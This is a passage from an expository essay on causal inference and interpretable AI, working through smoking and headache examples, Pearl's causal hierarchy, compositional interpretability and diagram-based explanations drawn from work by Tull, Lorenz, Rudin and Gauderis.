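In the formula for the joint distribution, this means dropping the factor for S and setting S to 1 wherever it appears as a parent:

$$P(B, L;\, \mathrm{do}(S{=}1)) = P(B)\,P(L \mid S{=}1, B)$$

The general version of this rule is the *truncated factorisation*. Summing over B gives the rate of cancer if everyone smoked:

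$$P(L{=}1;\, \mathrm{do}(S{=}1)) = 0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.20$$

For the rate among people who already smoke, we keep the original model and condition on S=1. Half the population smokes, and 0.13 of the population smokes and has cancer, so

$$P(L{=}1 \mid S{=}1) = \frac{0.13}{0.5} = 0.26$$

The two numbers differ because learning that someone smokes is evidence about their background condition, while making them smoke is not. Four-fifths of existing smokers have the condition, so their rate is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26. If everyone smoked, only half of smokers would have it.

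The same reasoning works for non-smokers. Only a fifth of them have the condition at present, so their rate is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08. If nobody smoked, half would have the condition, and the rate would be 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

| | Smokers (S=1) | Non-smokers (S=0) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed: P(L=1 given S) | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| After an intervention: P(L=1; do(S)) | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

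A ministry that treated the observed difference as the effect of smoking would therefore overstate that effect by a factor of 2.4, because more than half of the association in this model comes from the common cause.

A randomised controlled trial obtains the second row by experiment. Lorenz and Tull represent such a trial as an intervention that replaces the smoking box with a uniformly random choice, followed by ordinary conditioning. If a coin decides who smokes, the background condition is equally common in both groups, and comparing the groups gives 0.20 and 0.125. (As they acknowledge, no one could ethically run this trial.)

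Real policies seldom fix a variable completely. Lorenz and Tull therefore define interventions very broadly, and let the new mechanism be any channel that doesn't create a loop. Suppose a telephone helpline gets half of all smokers to give up. We can model it by keeping the original smoking box and adding a second box on top of it, which changes "smokes" to "doesn't smoke" with probability one half. Now 40% of people with the condition smoke, and 10% of those without it. The cancer rate in the whole population falls from 0.17 to

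$$0.5\,(0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.20) + 0.5\,(0.1 \times 0.10 + 0.9 \times 0.05) = 0.1475$$

which is halfway to the 0.125 that a complete ban would achieve. The calculation again relies on autonomy, because it gives people who quit the same risk as people who never smoked.

An intervention can also give a variable new causes. In one of Lorenz and Tull's examples, a policy gives people up to the age of 21 a 90% probability of not smoking and leaves older people's smoking unchanged. In a version of the model that includes age, the new smoking mechanism takes age as an input, which the old one did not. A hospital programme that helps patients stop smoking once they have lung cancer would need separate variables for smoking before and after the diagnosis, because the model cannot contain loops.

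### When observation is enough

The calculations so far used the complete model, including the probabilities that involve B. Researchers usually have less. They may have data on only some of the variables and partial knowledge of the graph, and want to know whether these are enough to determine the effect of an intervention.

Lorenz and Tull give the standard criterion, under which a quantity is *identifiable* from some data if all causal models that give the same data also give the same value for the quantity. When part of the graph is given, only models that fit that part count. To show that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to find two such models that give the same data but different values for the quantity.

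Even if we know that the graph of the smoking model is right, the effect of smoking is not identifiable from the survey that recorded only S and L, however many people take part. The original mechanisms predict a cancer rate of 0.20 if everyone smokes. If B instead had no effect on cancer, and smokers developed it with probability 0.26 and non-smokers with probability 0.08, the survey results would be the same, but the predicted rate if everyone smokes would be 0.26.

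If the survey also measured B, the effect would be identifiable, because

$$P(L;\, \mathrm{do}(S{=}s)) = \sum_B P(L \mid S{=}s, B)\,P(B)$$

contains only observable proportions. (Each combination of S and B has to occur in the population, or there is nothing to estimate.)

Measuring the common cause is not always necessary. In the version of the model with tar, smoking affects cancer only through the amount of tar T, and the background condition has no effect on tar. Here the effect of smoking is

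$$P(L;\, \mathrm{do}(S{=}s)) = \sum_T P(T \mid S{=}s) \sum_B P(L \mid T, B)\,P(B)$$

which still contains the unmeasured B. But we can split the population into smokers and non-smokers, and write P(B) as the sum of P(B | s′) P(s′) over both values s′ of smoking. Within each group, tar carries no information about B. Once we know T and B, smoking carries no further information about cancer. The sum over B therefore reduces to quantities that a survey of S, T and L can supply:

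$$P(L;\, \mathrm{do}(S{=}s)) = \sum_T P(T \mid S{=}s) \sum_{s'} P(L \mid T, S{=}s')\,P(S{=}s')$$

Jin Tian and Pearl found that if we intervene on a single variable, the effect on all the others is identifiable exactly when no chain of hidden common causes connects that variable to one of its children. If the model leaves out tar, smoking and its child, cancer, share the hidden cause B, so the condition fails. If the model includes tar, the condition holds, because smoking's only child is tar, which B doesn't affect. Jacobs and colleagues restated the condition as a requirement on the shape of the network diagram, and Lorenz and Tull extend their result beyond do-interventions.

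Complete algorithms exist for do-interventions in general. They take a graph, a description of the data and a query, and return either a formula or the result that none exists. They assume the graph is correct. In the tar example, the formula is correct only if smoking affects cancer solely through tar and the background condition B doesn't affect tar, and a survey that leaves out B can't establish both.

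### What would have happened to Mary?

Some causal questions are about a particular case that has already happened. Lorenz and Tull use an example from the literature in which Mary took no aspirin one night and woke up with a headache the next day. The question is whether she would have had the headache if she had taken an aspirin.

The question is about Mary as she was last night, with everything else the same. In a structural causal model, "everything else" means the random background variables. Let A be whether Mary takes an aspirin and H whether she wakes up with a headache. One function sets A from a background variable U_A. Another sets H from A and a second background variable U_H, which covers everything else about Mary and her evening that affects whether she gets a headache. If we knew U_H, we could put it into the second function with A set to "took an aspirin" and compute whether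 she would have woken up with a headache.

Usually we don't know it. Lorenz and Tull therefore draw the model twice, as two parallel worlds, and copy the background variables into both. The calculation has three steps:

1. In the actual world, condition on what happened, namely no aspirin and a headache. This changes the probabilities of the values of U_H, since some of them would not have led to a headache.
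2. In the other world, replace the aspirin mechanism with the fixed value "took an aspirin".
3. Calculate the probability of a headache in the second world, using the updated probabilities of U_H.

The result is a *causal counterfactual*. Despite their name, counterfactual explanations in XAI generally don't involve this calculation. Lorenz and Tull compare the intervention in the second step to the "small miracle" in David Lewis's philosophical account of counterfactuals. Everything that led Mary to skip the aspirin stays the same, but she takes one anyway.

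Copying the background variables into the second world keeps the question about Mary. If the second world had a fresh draw of U_H, the calculation would describe some other person who takes an aspirin, and Mary's headache would not affect the result.

Two invented models show how much information a counterfactual requires. In both, U_H sorts people into types according to when they would get a headache.

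| Gets a headache | Model one | Model two |
|---|---|---|
| With or without aspirin | 20% | 0% |
| Only without aspirin | 30% | 50% |
| Only with aspirin | 0% | 20% |
| Never | 50% | 30% |

In model one, the headache rate is 20% + 30% = 50% without aspirin and 20% with it. The rates are the same in model two, but different people get headaches with aspirin. A randomised trial would find the same rates under either model, however many people it enrolled.

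Mary had a headache without aspirin. In model one, she belongs to the 20% who get one regardless or to the 30% who get one only without aspirin, so the probability that she would still have had it is

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.30} = 0.4$$

In model two, everyone who gets a headache without aspirin would have avoided it with aspirin, so the probability that Mary would still have had a headache is 0. Both models fit the same trial results, but the chance that aspirin would have prevented Mary's headache is 60% in one and 100% in the other.

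The trial still narrows the answer to between 0 and 0.4, and the two models give the extremes. Only 20% of people get a headache with aspirin, so at most 20% get one with or without it, and Mary's probability can't exceed 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. Assuming that aspirin never causes a headache rules out the third row of the table, which leaves model one and an answer of exactly 0.4. So whether a counterfactual is identifiable depends on the assumptions as well as the data, as it does for interventions.

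No experiment can directly check the answer to a counterfactual question. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) points out that we can't go back to people who received a drug and see how they would have behaved without it. Lorenz and Tull hold that counterfactual claims can't be verified empirically even in principle, so they object to the common paraphrase of counterfactuals as "what if" questions. "What if I take an aspirin tonight?" is a question about an intervention, and Mary can answer it by taking one.

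The method also assumes that the underlying process is deterministic, as they say. If some headaches are due to pure chance, no fact about last night settles whether Mary would have had one, and U_H doesn't represent anything real. The arithmetic would still work, but it is unclear what the 0.4 would be a probability of.

### The causal hierarchy

The smoking and headache examples involve three kinds of question, which make up *Pearl's causal hierarchy*, also called the ladder of causation. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels the three levels "seeing", "doing" and "imagining".

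Seeing covers questions about what we can learn about one thing from observing another, such as how common cancer is among smokers. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* places supervised and unsupervised learning at this level, which together cover much of machine learning. Doing concerns interventions, such as making everyone smoke. A machine-learning example is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between several options and learns from the results. Imagining covers questions about how a past event would have turned out if one thing had been different, like the question about Mary.

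A model that can answer questions at one level of the causal hierarchy can also answer those at the levels below. Counterfactual distributions determine the interventional ones, and the observational distribution is the result of an intervention that changes nothing. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes this move downwards as a kind of projection. The lower levels lack information needed to answer questions at the higher ones. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) calls the hierarchy strict and refers to a result known as the causal hierarchy theorem. Earlier examples showed this missing information at both steps up the hierarchy. The survey of smoking and cancer was compatible with cancer rates of 0.26, 0.17 and 0.20 if everyone smoked, and the headache trial was compatible with both 0.4 and 0 for Mary.

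The gap between doing and imagining is easier to see in terms of *potential outcomes*, the results a person would have under each possible treatment. Many statisticians use them to describe causal effects. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates the hierarchy in these terms, moving from marginal to joint and individualized potential outcomes. In the headache example, everyone has one potential outcome with aspirin and another without it. A trial shows how common headaches are with and without aspirin, but we see only one outcome per participant, so we can't learn from the trial how the two outcomes are paired within a person. The two headache models have the same headache rates but different pairings.

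Observational data can be used to predict the effects of interventions when combined with causal knowledge. The tar formula predicts the effect of smoking with a survey as its only data, because the graph supplies causal knowledge that the survey lacks. This is consistent with the hierarchy, which only rules out getting the answer from the survey without any such knowledge. According to Tull and colleagues, identifying causal effects requires more detailed causal knowledge than identifying statistical quantities, and identifying counterfactuals requires still more.

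### Compositional frameworks

Tull and colleagues place the hierarchy within a wider classification of models. When a model is drawn as a diagram, one can ask whether its parts have a meaning and whether they can be used to compute anything besides the model's output. The second question concerns the model's *compositional framework*, roughly the kinds of reasoning that its structure supports.

Input-output models are the most basic framework. You can supply inputs, or a probability distribution over inputs, obtain the outputs, and ignore those that don't interest you. Some models allow nothing more, and Tull and colleagues give sparse linear regression as an example. Each weight and variable in it has a clear meaning and appears in the diagram, but there is no rule for using the parts on their own to calculate anything further.

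Statistical models also allow conditioning. The smoking diagram, treated as a plain Bayesian network, gives the probability that a lung cancer patient smokes as 0.13/0.17, or about 0.76. Conditioning is harder when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a scan points to cancer with a weight of 80 to 20. One method, *Jeffrey updating*, takes 0.8 as the patient's new probability of cancer, which raises the probability that the patient smokes from 0.50 to about 0.70. The other, *Pearl updating*, treats 80 to 20 as the strength of the evidence and combines it with the original cancer rate of 0.17. This gives a probability of only about 0.45 for cancer and about 0.59 for smoking. Tull and colleagues regard both methods as natural, and the framework includes both, so the user has to decide which one fits the scan.

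Causal models add interventions, and those with deterministic mechanisms add counterfactuals. Each framework in the table includes the calculations of the ones above it.

| Framework | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output model | Outputs for chosen inputs | A loan model's score for one applicant |
| Statistical model | Conditioning on evidence | Cancer among people who smoke: 0.26 |
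| Causal Bayesian network | Interventions | Cancer if everyone smoked: 0.20 |
| Structural causal model | Causal counterfactuals | Mary's headache in model one: 0.4 |

Tull and colleagues describe a framework for language models that does not fit on this ladder. Its basic operations are to calculate a representation of a text and then apply further processes that answer questions about it.

They do not define "framework" in general, and they leave open whether an illuminating definition exists. Without a definition, nobody can prove which framework a new kind of model belongs to, or that a list of its permitted calculations is complete. A definition would have to refer to more than the diagram and the numbers, since these are the same in the second and third rows of the table.

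A framework also doesn't depend on what the parts mean to people. Someone given the smoking model without its labels, and told only that the boxes were autonomous mechanisms, could still calculate the 0.20 correctly.

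## When is a causal model interpretable?

Tull and colleagues treat the labels that make the smoking model readable as separate from the model itself, and call them an *interpretation*. The same kind of model may have an interpretation in one setting but not in another.

### Labelling a slippery floor

Tull and colleagues give the example of a small causal model that predicts how slippery the floor outside a house will be. The season determines how much it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler determine how wet the ground is, and wetness determines slipperiness. The season has no box, so this is an open causal model with the season as its input. Tull and colleagues do not specify the functions, so those in the last column below are invented.

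| Box | Term for the box | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Season → sprinkler | Sprinkler activation | On in summer, otherwise off |
| Season → rain | Average rainfall | Winter 3, spring 2, summer 0.5, autumn 3 |
| Sprinkler, rain → wetness | Total moisture | Rain, plus 2 if the sprinkler is on |
| Wetness → slipperiness | Inducing slipperiness | Wetness divided by 5, but at most 1 |

In summer, the model predicts 0.5 mm of rain, 2.5 mm of water on the ground and a slipperiness of 0.5. In winter it predicts 3 mm of rain, 3 mm of water and a slipperiness of 0.6.

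To interpret the model, we start with a collection of terms that people understand, which Tull and colleagues call "human-friendly". Some of these terms describe variables, such as "rain", and others describe processes, such as "average rainfall". Two maps connect the model to these terms.

The *abstract interpretation* assigns terms to the variables and boxes of the diagram. It doesn't depend on the functions. A box can have a term only if every variable entering or leaving it has one.

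The *concrete interpretation* assigns terms to values and functions. For the sprinkler, 1 means "on" and 0 means "off". For rain, a positive number r means r millimetres, and zero or any negative number means "no rain". Both maps may be partial, so some parts of the model can have no meaning assigned.

The number 0.5 appears twice in the summer prediction, once as half a millimetre of rain and once as a degree of slipperiness halfway up the scale. Rain, wetness and slipperiness all take real numbers as values, so we can't tell from the number alone which meaning applies. Tull and colleagues make the same point about a 0.5 that might be a brightness or a size. Their concrete interpretation therefore assigns a meaning to a value only together with its variable. Likewise, it assigns a meaning to a function only together with its input and output variables. "Divide by 5, but at most 1" describes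 how water makes a floor slippery when it maps wetness to slipperiness, but it would describe drainage if it mapped rain to wetness.

A variable has a concrete interpretation only if all its values have a meaning. Strictly speaking, slipperiness doesn't meet this condition, because Tull and colleagues allow it to be any real number but give a meaning only to numbers from 0 to 1. Restricting the variable to that range would solve the problem.

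Finally, the two maps have to agree. If the abstract interpretation maps a box to "average rainfall", the concrete interpretation can't map the function inside it to "average temperature". This condition applies only where the concrete interpretation covers the function, so someone could satisfy it automatically by labelling every box and leaving the functions uninterpreted. Maps that agree can still be wrong. If the rainfall function made summer the wettest season at a house with dry summers, both maps could still use the label "average rainfall", and finding the mistake would require measuring the rainfall.

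### Complete interpretations

An interpretation is *complete* if every variable and every box has a term, and *complete concrete* if every variable also has a concrete interpretation. Tull and colleagues call a model with a complete interpretation *compositionally interpretable*. Such models include the usual intrinsically interpretable models and causal models whose parts people understand. They consider compositional interpretability most useful when the interpretation is also concrete and the model's structure matches the structure of what it describes.

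Read literally, the definition also counts some opaque models as interpretable. We could draw a bank's neural network as a single box, with income and savings as inputs and a decision as output, and label the box "predicts who will repay". Every variable and box would then have a term. Tull and colleagues interpret a one-box classifier as the process that maps each input to its correct label, and note that this doesn't explain how the classifier does so.

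In an earlier extended abstract, *Towards Compositional Interpretability*, Tull, Lorenz and Clark avoided this problem by reserving the term for models with interesting internal structure, which excluded black boxes and fully connected neural networks. They also called compositional interpretability a matter of degree. This seems the better approach, since a diagram with one labelled box and a diagram with forty can both have complete interpretations, but there is far more to inspect in the second.

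The definition also doesn't guarantee a term for the whole model. We may understand all four boxes of the floor model and still have no concept for the process that leads from season to slipperiness. Tull and colleagues describe a stronger kind of interpretation in which the human terms also compose, so that the meanings of the parts determine the meaning of any larger piece. They don't require it, because most models that matter to XAI don't have such an orderly set of terms. Readers therefore have to work out partly for themselves how the meanings combine.

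A diagram, an interpretation and causal status (the claim that the boxes are autonomous mechanisms in the world) are separate properties of a model.

| Model | Diagram | Interpretation | Causal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network for lending | Yes | Usually inputs and outputs only | No |
| Sparse linear regression for lending | Yes | Complete | No |
| Smoking model without its labels | Yes | None | Yes |
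| Slippery-floor model | Yes | Complete | Yes |

These three are easy to confuse because a typical textbook causal graph has all of them. The linear regression would show an applicant exactly how much her income counted, but nobody claims that its weights describe what makes people repay.

### Causes that nobody can name

The observed variables in a causal model usually have an interpretation from the outset, because somebody chose to record age or smoking and knows what the figures mean. Hidden variables may not have one. Sometimes a hidden variable is well understood and simply wasn't measured. In one version of the smoking model, Tull and colleagues use B for relevant background conditions such as education and socio-economic status. This gives B an abstract interpretation, but its individual values have no specified meaning. A modeller may also include a hidden common cause only because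 she can't rule one out, in which case the variable has no interpretation at all.

A box can have a term only if all its variables do, so one unnamed variable can leave several boxes without an interpretation. Suppose B is an unknown common cause of smoking and lung cancer. B is the output of its own box and an input to the boxes for smoking and cancer, so none of the three boxes can have an interpretation, even though we know what smoking and cancer are.

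The random background variables of a structural causal model cause the same problem more widely. Tull and colleagues note that these variables usually have no interpretation. In the lung cancer example, they were numbered tickets, and drawing ticket 7 doesn't correspond to any known fact about a person. Every function in a structural causal model takes a background variable as an input, so if there are no terms for these variables, there can be none for the functions either. The smoking model can therefore be compositionally interpretable as a causal Bayesian network but lose this property when we refine it into the structural causal model needed for counterfactuals.

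One option is to label the background variable "everything else that affects whether this person develops cancer". This may be an acceptable term, but a doctor couldn't use it to check what the function does on ticket 7. It may be better to read the model at the coarser level, where each function and its background variable form a single random box. The doctor can then ask whether 30% is the right cancer risk for smokers with the condition. But a counterfactual about one patient would still depend on the finer model, including the parts she can't check.

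### Rudin's case for readable models

Much of the motivation for models with readable parts comes from Rudin, who argues that people should use them for high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes with post-hoc explanations. As Tull and colleagues report her argument, an explanation that matched the original model completely would equal it, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and one that is wrong 10% of the time may be unacceptable in a court or hospital.

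Rudin also objects that many explanations leave out how a model uses its information. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. She points out that the maps for different classes can look essentially the same, so the explanation of why an image might contain a Siberian husky could also explain why it might contain a flute.

To support her view that readable models often lose little or no accuracy, she offers the following list, which she claims performs as well as COMPAS:

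- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The dilemma about faithfulness is weaker than it looks, because an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. For a 22-year-old with three prior offences, changing the person's sex would not change this list's prediction. That statement is exactly true, though it is far from a full description of the list. Rudin's argument therefore works against explanations that replace the whole model with a simplified substitute, but it doesn't rule out exact statements about part of the model's behaviour.

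The other half of the dilemma also depends on what "equal" means. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where its intermediate steps match as well. Two models can compute the same function in different ways, and one may be much easier to read. A perfect behaviourally faithful explanation could therefore be a readable replacement for the original model, which is the kind of model Rudin wants people to use anyway. The list above isn't an explanation of COMPAS in either sense, since two models can perform equally well and still make different predictions about the same people.

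One short list matched one tool's accuracy, which supports the claim for that task but is little evidence about X-rays or text. Tull and colleagues don't need the claim to hold for every task, because they argue only that some decisions matter enough to justify the effort of building a model specifically for them, using expert knowledge and algorithms that look for causal structure. They also argue that people should do this more often.

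Rudin argues for models with labels and visible steps. Her argument doesn't depend on causation, since a regression can have these features too, and her list doesn't imply that being 19 and male causes anyone to be arrested. Because a causal model can lack these features, her argument applies only to causal models that people can read.

### Whether size matters

Tull and colleagues consider a huge rule-based model just as interpretable as a small one if every variable and process in it has a concrete interpretation, though people might need a software tool to trace its decisions. They treat size as a matter of simplicity, not of interpretability as such. They therefore disagree with the usual view that rule-based and linear models are interpretable only when they are small.

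This follows because they prefer decomposability to simulatability in Lipton's classification. A growing model eventually becomes too large to hold in mind at once, but adding another understandable part doesn't make the existing ones harder to understand.

This is convincing for some models and questions. A decision tree that asks sixteen yes-or-no questions along every path has 65,536 leaves. Nobody could understand the whole tree at once, but an applicant could follow her own path in a few minutes. It is much harder to find out by hand whether the tree ever treats two applicants differently because of their sex, although a program could give an exact answer by comparing all the leaves.

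Other models are harder to defend as interpretable. In a linear model with 10,000 non-zero weights, every prediction is a sum of up to 10,000 terms, so an applicant has no short path to follow. The table for a causal mechanism can grow even faster. The lung cancer table has four rows because cancer has two yes-or-no causes, but with twenty such causes it would have more than a million. Each row would still have a clear meaning, the risk for people with that combination of causes, but the doctor who could dispute a single number in the small table could not realistically check the large one.

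A tool helps if its output is exact and short. If it summarises 10,000 terms by reporting the ten largest, it produces a simplified account of a larger model, and Rudin's objection applies again.

It still makes sense to separate meaning from size, because the remedies differ. An unlabelled model with three variables needs labels, while a fully labelled model with 10,000 needs pruning or better tools. But Tull and colleagues also say that the large model is no less interpretable. If a person has to understand a decision, a model can be too big for that purpose, even if we don't call it uninterpretable.

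### Who decides what is human-friendly?

The main objection to the definition is that it doesn't specify what makes a term human-friendly. Tull and colleagues acknowledge this and call the definition semi-formal. They leave the researcher, the user or the person receiving the explanation to decide which terms qualify, and point out that most people in the field accept some subjectivity.

Some of this freedom is reasonable, because different people need different vocabularies. "Total moisture" may be a good term for a gardener but useless to a four-year-old, and a cardiologist needs different terms from her patient. Anyone who offers an interpretation should therefore state whom it is for. Otherwise, calling a model compositionally interpretable means only that somebody accepted the labels.

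Labels can also be false, which is a more serious problem than being unfamiliar. Tull and colleagues draw on criticism of XAI by Timo Freiesleben and Gunnar König, who doubt that neural networks must learn the concepts people use. A unit might activate whenever an image contains a dog, yet play a different role in the network's calculation than the concept "dog" plays in human reasoning. Someone who labels the unit "dog" has found a real correlation, but may predict the network's behaviour badly.

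Labels are easier to check in causal models of measured quantities. The label "rain" is attached to rainfall records, so anyone can compare the box called "average rainfall" with them. Variables that a model learns have no such records, so their labels need another kind of test.

### Measuring an explanation

Gauderis and colleagues try to supply such tests in a workshop paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They start from the definition of a compositional model and likewise use two maps into human terms. I_S explains a component by its place in the diagram, and I_C explains it by what it computes. The two maps must again agree, and they regard this agreement as the cornerstone of the definition.

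Unlike Tull and colleagues, Gauderis and colleagues define I_C on spaces and functions without recording which variables these belong to. They argue that components with identical behaviour should not have different explanations because of superficial differences in structure. Taken literally, this definition would rule out the labels in the floor model, because rain, wetness and slipperiness all use the same space of real numbers. Tagging each space with its variable, as Tull and colleagues do, would allow these labels. But it would also allow two identical functions to have different explanations, so the condition would no longer rule out all the misleading labels that Gauderis and colleagues worry about.

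Their measure of *compositional faithfulness* is stricter than anything in Tull and colleagues' definition. For each box f that the explanation covers, someone should be able to reconstruct the function from the explanation. If I_C* is the reconstruction, d a measure of the difference between two functions, and ε the error we are willing to accept, the requirement is

$$d\big([\![f]\!],\; I_C^*(I_S(f))\big) \le \epsilon$$

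"Average rainfall" fails this test because it contains no figures. "It rains 2 mm in every season" passes if we accept errors of up to 1.5 mm. Compared with the invented rainfall function, it is exact in spring, off by 1 mm in winter and autumn, and off by 1.5 mm in summer.

Gauderis and colleagues say that reconstructing every component recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true when the reconstructions are exact, but small errors can change the conclusion. For example, an explanation of the rainfall box that gives 2 mm in every season passes its check. The predicted slipperiness is then 0.8 in summer and 0.4 in winter, while the original model gave 0.5 and 0.6, so summer becomes the more slippery season instead of winter. A user who wants to compare seasons would have to check the final output as well as each box.

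The other measure is complexity, for which they use *description length*, the number of bits needed to write something down. For a model M with diagram D, the total is

$$L(M, I_S) = L(D) + \sum_f L([\![f]\!]) + L(I_C)$$

The terms are the complexity of describing the wiring, of describing the function in each box, and of relating those functions to human concepts. The first two terms together make up the *representation complexity*. The last is the *interpretation complexity*, which depends on the person.

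Their main theorem is that this total is at least as large as the length of the shortest description of the explanation itself:

$$L(I_S(D)) \le L(M, I_S)$$

Since the two maps agree, applying I_C to the function that the whole model computes gives the explanation, so we can describe the explanation by describing that function and I_C. The wiring and the functions of the parts determine the function of the whole, so we can describe them instead. Adding the complexities of describing I_C, the wiring and the parts' functions gives the bound.

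The theorem gives a reason to look for a diagram of the same model that takes fewer bits. In one example, a classifier takes 64 input features and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. Each parameter counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire as 16. The classifier takes 2,096 bits as a single box. A diagram with separate parts for animal and colour takes 1,824 bits, although the colour part still receives a signal from the animal part. Removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744 bits.

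A diagram that takes fewer bits to represent isn't necessarily easier to understand, since its parts may be stranger. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a *parsimony criterion*, which requires the new diagram to save at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation, so the total doesn't rise. They can guarantee this if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret, but designing such a code requires already knowing which models those are, at least well enough to rank them. They suggest building in a preference for features such as sparsity and hierarchy, hoping that models that compress well will also be ones people understand. They note that their theorems don't assume this.

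If the new diagram computes exactly the same function and I_C stays the same, the explanation of the whole model doesn't change, and neither does the length of its shortest description. Only the theorem's upper bound on that length falls. The change may still be worthwhile, because it shortens the route from the parts to the explanation, which a reader of the diagram would follow.

Gauderis and colleagues give size more weight than Tull and colleagues do, by including complexity in the quality of an explanation. They warn that an exponentially large diagram undermines faithfulness, because nobody could work out how all its parts interact. Their formula puts the subjective part of the problem in a single term, but they don't measure that term. For the animal classifier, they simply state that separating colour from animal doesn't raise the interpretation complexity. This is plausible, but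 only people trying to understand the two diagrams could confirm it.

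## What explanations can be read from the diagram of a causal model?

The slippery-floor model has a complete interpretation, so Tull and colleagues think it can serve as its own explanation. But someone who asks why the model predicts a slippery floor in autumn wants a more specific answer. Tull and colleagues describe three ways to get one from a diagram. We can look for missing connections, alter part of the diagram and see what changes, or derive the output step by step.

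### Missing connections

Suppose a process c has inputs A and B and outputs C and D. B has *no influence* on C if, once we discard D, we can calculate C from A alone:

$$(\mathrm{id}_C \otimes \mathrm{discard}_D)\circ c \;=\; d \otimes \mathrm{discard}_B$$

Here d is some process from A to C. For probabilities, the condition means that the distribution of C given A and B is the same for every value of B.

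We can often find such relations without calculation. If no path leads up the diagram from an input to an output, that input has no influence on that output. To prove this, we discard the other outputs and keep deleting boxes whose outputs are all discarded, until the input itself is discarded.

The smoking model has no inputs, but we can make the same argument about an intervention. For example, we can find out whether giving people lung cancer would change how many of them smoke.

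1. Replace the lung cancer box with the fixed value "has cancer". This value has no inputs, so the wires from S and B that used to enter the box now end in discards.
2. Each of these wires was one of two copies, so remove it along with its copying dot.
3. Discard L, since the question is only about S.

With x for a discard, this leaves

```
  S       x
  |       |
[c_S]   [L=1]
  |
[c_B]
```

The fixed value on the right now disappears too, and c_B followed by c_S gives the usual smoking rate of 50%. The result would be the same if we fixed "no cancer" instead, or replaced the lung cancer box with any other mechanism that doesn't create a loop. Tull and colleagues note that this argument is a special case of the third rule of Pearl's do-calculus. About 76% of people with lung cancer in this model smoke, which is consistent with the result because that figure comes from conditioning, not from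 an intervention.

A path from one variable to another makes influence possible but does not guarantee it. For example, two paths lead from the season to slipperiness, one through rain and one through the sprinkler. If the sprinkler always topped up the rain to exactly 3 mm, the floor would be equally slippery all year, and the season would have no influence on slipperiness despite both paths.

This is why a fully connected neural network offers no such guarantees. In a lending network with one middle layer of twenty neurons, for example, the applicant's postcode would reach the decision through all twenty. It would have no influence only if its effects cancelled out for every possible applicant, which the diagram can't show. Tull and colleagues observe that in trained deep networks, no-influence relations are typically only approximate.

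If a lending model's diagram had no path from postcode to decision, the bank could tell, without testing the model on any applicants, that changing the postcode while keeping the other inputs fixed would never change the decision. Decisions could still differ between postcodes, since people in different areas may have different incomes.

### Altering the diagram

Tull and colleagues use the term *diagram surgery*, taken from Jacobs and colleagues, for any change to a fragment of a diagram that produces a new, related diagram. Intervening on a causal model is one example. Changing a model's inputs is another, so counterfactual explanations in XAI are also a simple kind of surgery.

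The least invasive kind only reads a variable. We copy an internal wire and attach a box that translates its value into terms we understand. For example, Tull and colleagues suggest attaching a sentiment classifier to a network that reads a film review word by word, to see how words such as "not" and "good" change the result. This shows what information the wire carries. To find out whether the rest of the model uses this information, we have to change the wire's value.

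In an example from Tull and colleagues, a model has inputs X₁ and X₂, intermediate variables V₁ and V₂, and output O. Changing X₂ flips the output from o to o′, and a counterfactual explanation would contain only this fact. With the new input, V₂ takes the value v. Setting V₂ to v directly makes the output o′ whatever the value of V₁. Tull and colleagues conclude that the flip "really came down to" changing V₂, which depends on X₂.

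We can try this on the floor model by adding an invented second input, a hosepipe ban that keeps the sprinkler off. We also call the floor slippery if its slipperiness is at least 0.4, which takes 2 mm of water. The season is X₁, the ban is X₂, rain is V₁ and the sprinkler is V₂.

| Situation | Rain | Sprinkler | Water | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, ban | 0.5 mm | Off | 0.5 mm | Not slippery |
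| Summer, no ban | 0.5 mm | On | 2.5 mm | Slippery |
| Sprinkler set to on, any rainfall r | r | On | r + 2 mm | Slippery |
| Summer, no ban, sprinkler set to off | 0.5 mm | Off | 0.5 mm | Not slippery |

The first two rows give the counterfactual explanation that without the ban, the floor would have been slippery. The third row is Tull and colleagues' test, which shows that the sprinkler makes the floor slippery without any contribution from the rain.

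Their test is not quite enough in general, because it shows only that V₂ = v is sufficient for the new output. Suppose lifting the ban also led somebody to leave a tap running, which would flood the floor on its own. The sprinkler would still pass the test, but turning it off wouldn't prevent a slippery floor. The fourth row, in which the ban is lifted but the sprinkler is kept off, rules this out. Together, the two tests show that lifting the ban flips the output through its effect on the sprinkler.

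This gives the householder information that the counterfactual explanation leaves out. She can infer that lifting the ban would make no difference if the sprinkler were broken, and that leaving the sprinkler off would keep the floor safe in summer with or without a ban.

Surgery can also reveal effects that nearly cancel. Without a ban, going from summer to winter raises slipperiness only from 0.5 to 0.6, so the season seems to matter little. If we keep the sprinkler on, however, the extra winter rain raises slipperiness from 0.5 to 1. If we keep the rain at its summer level, switching off the sprinkler lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1. The small overall change of 0.1 is therefore the sum of an increase of 0.5 and a decrease of 0.4. (The two effects add up so neatly because these functions are simple. With other functions, the effect of the rain could depend on whether the sprinkler was on.)

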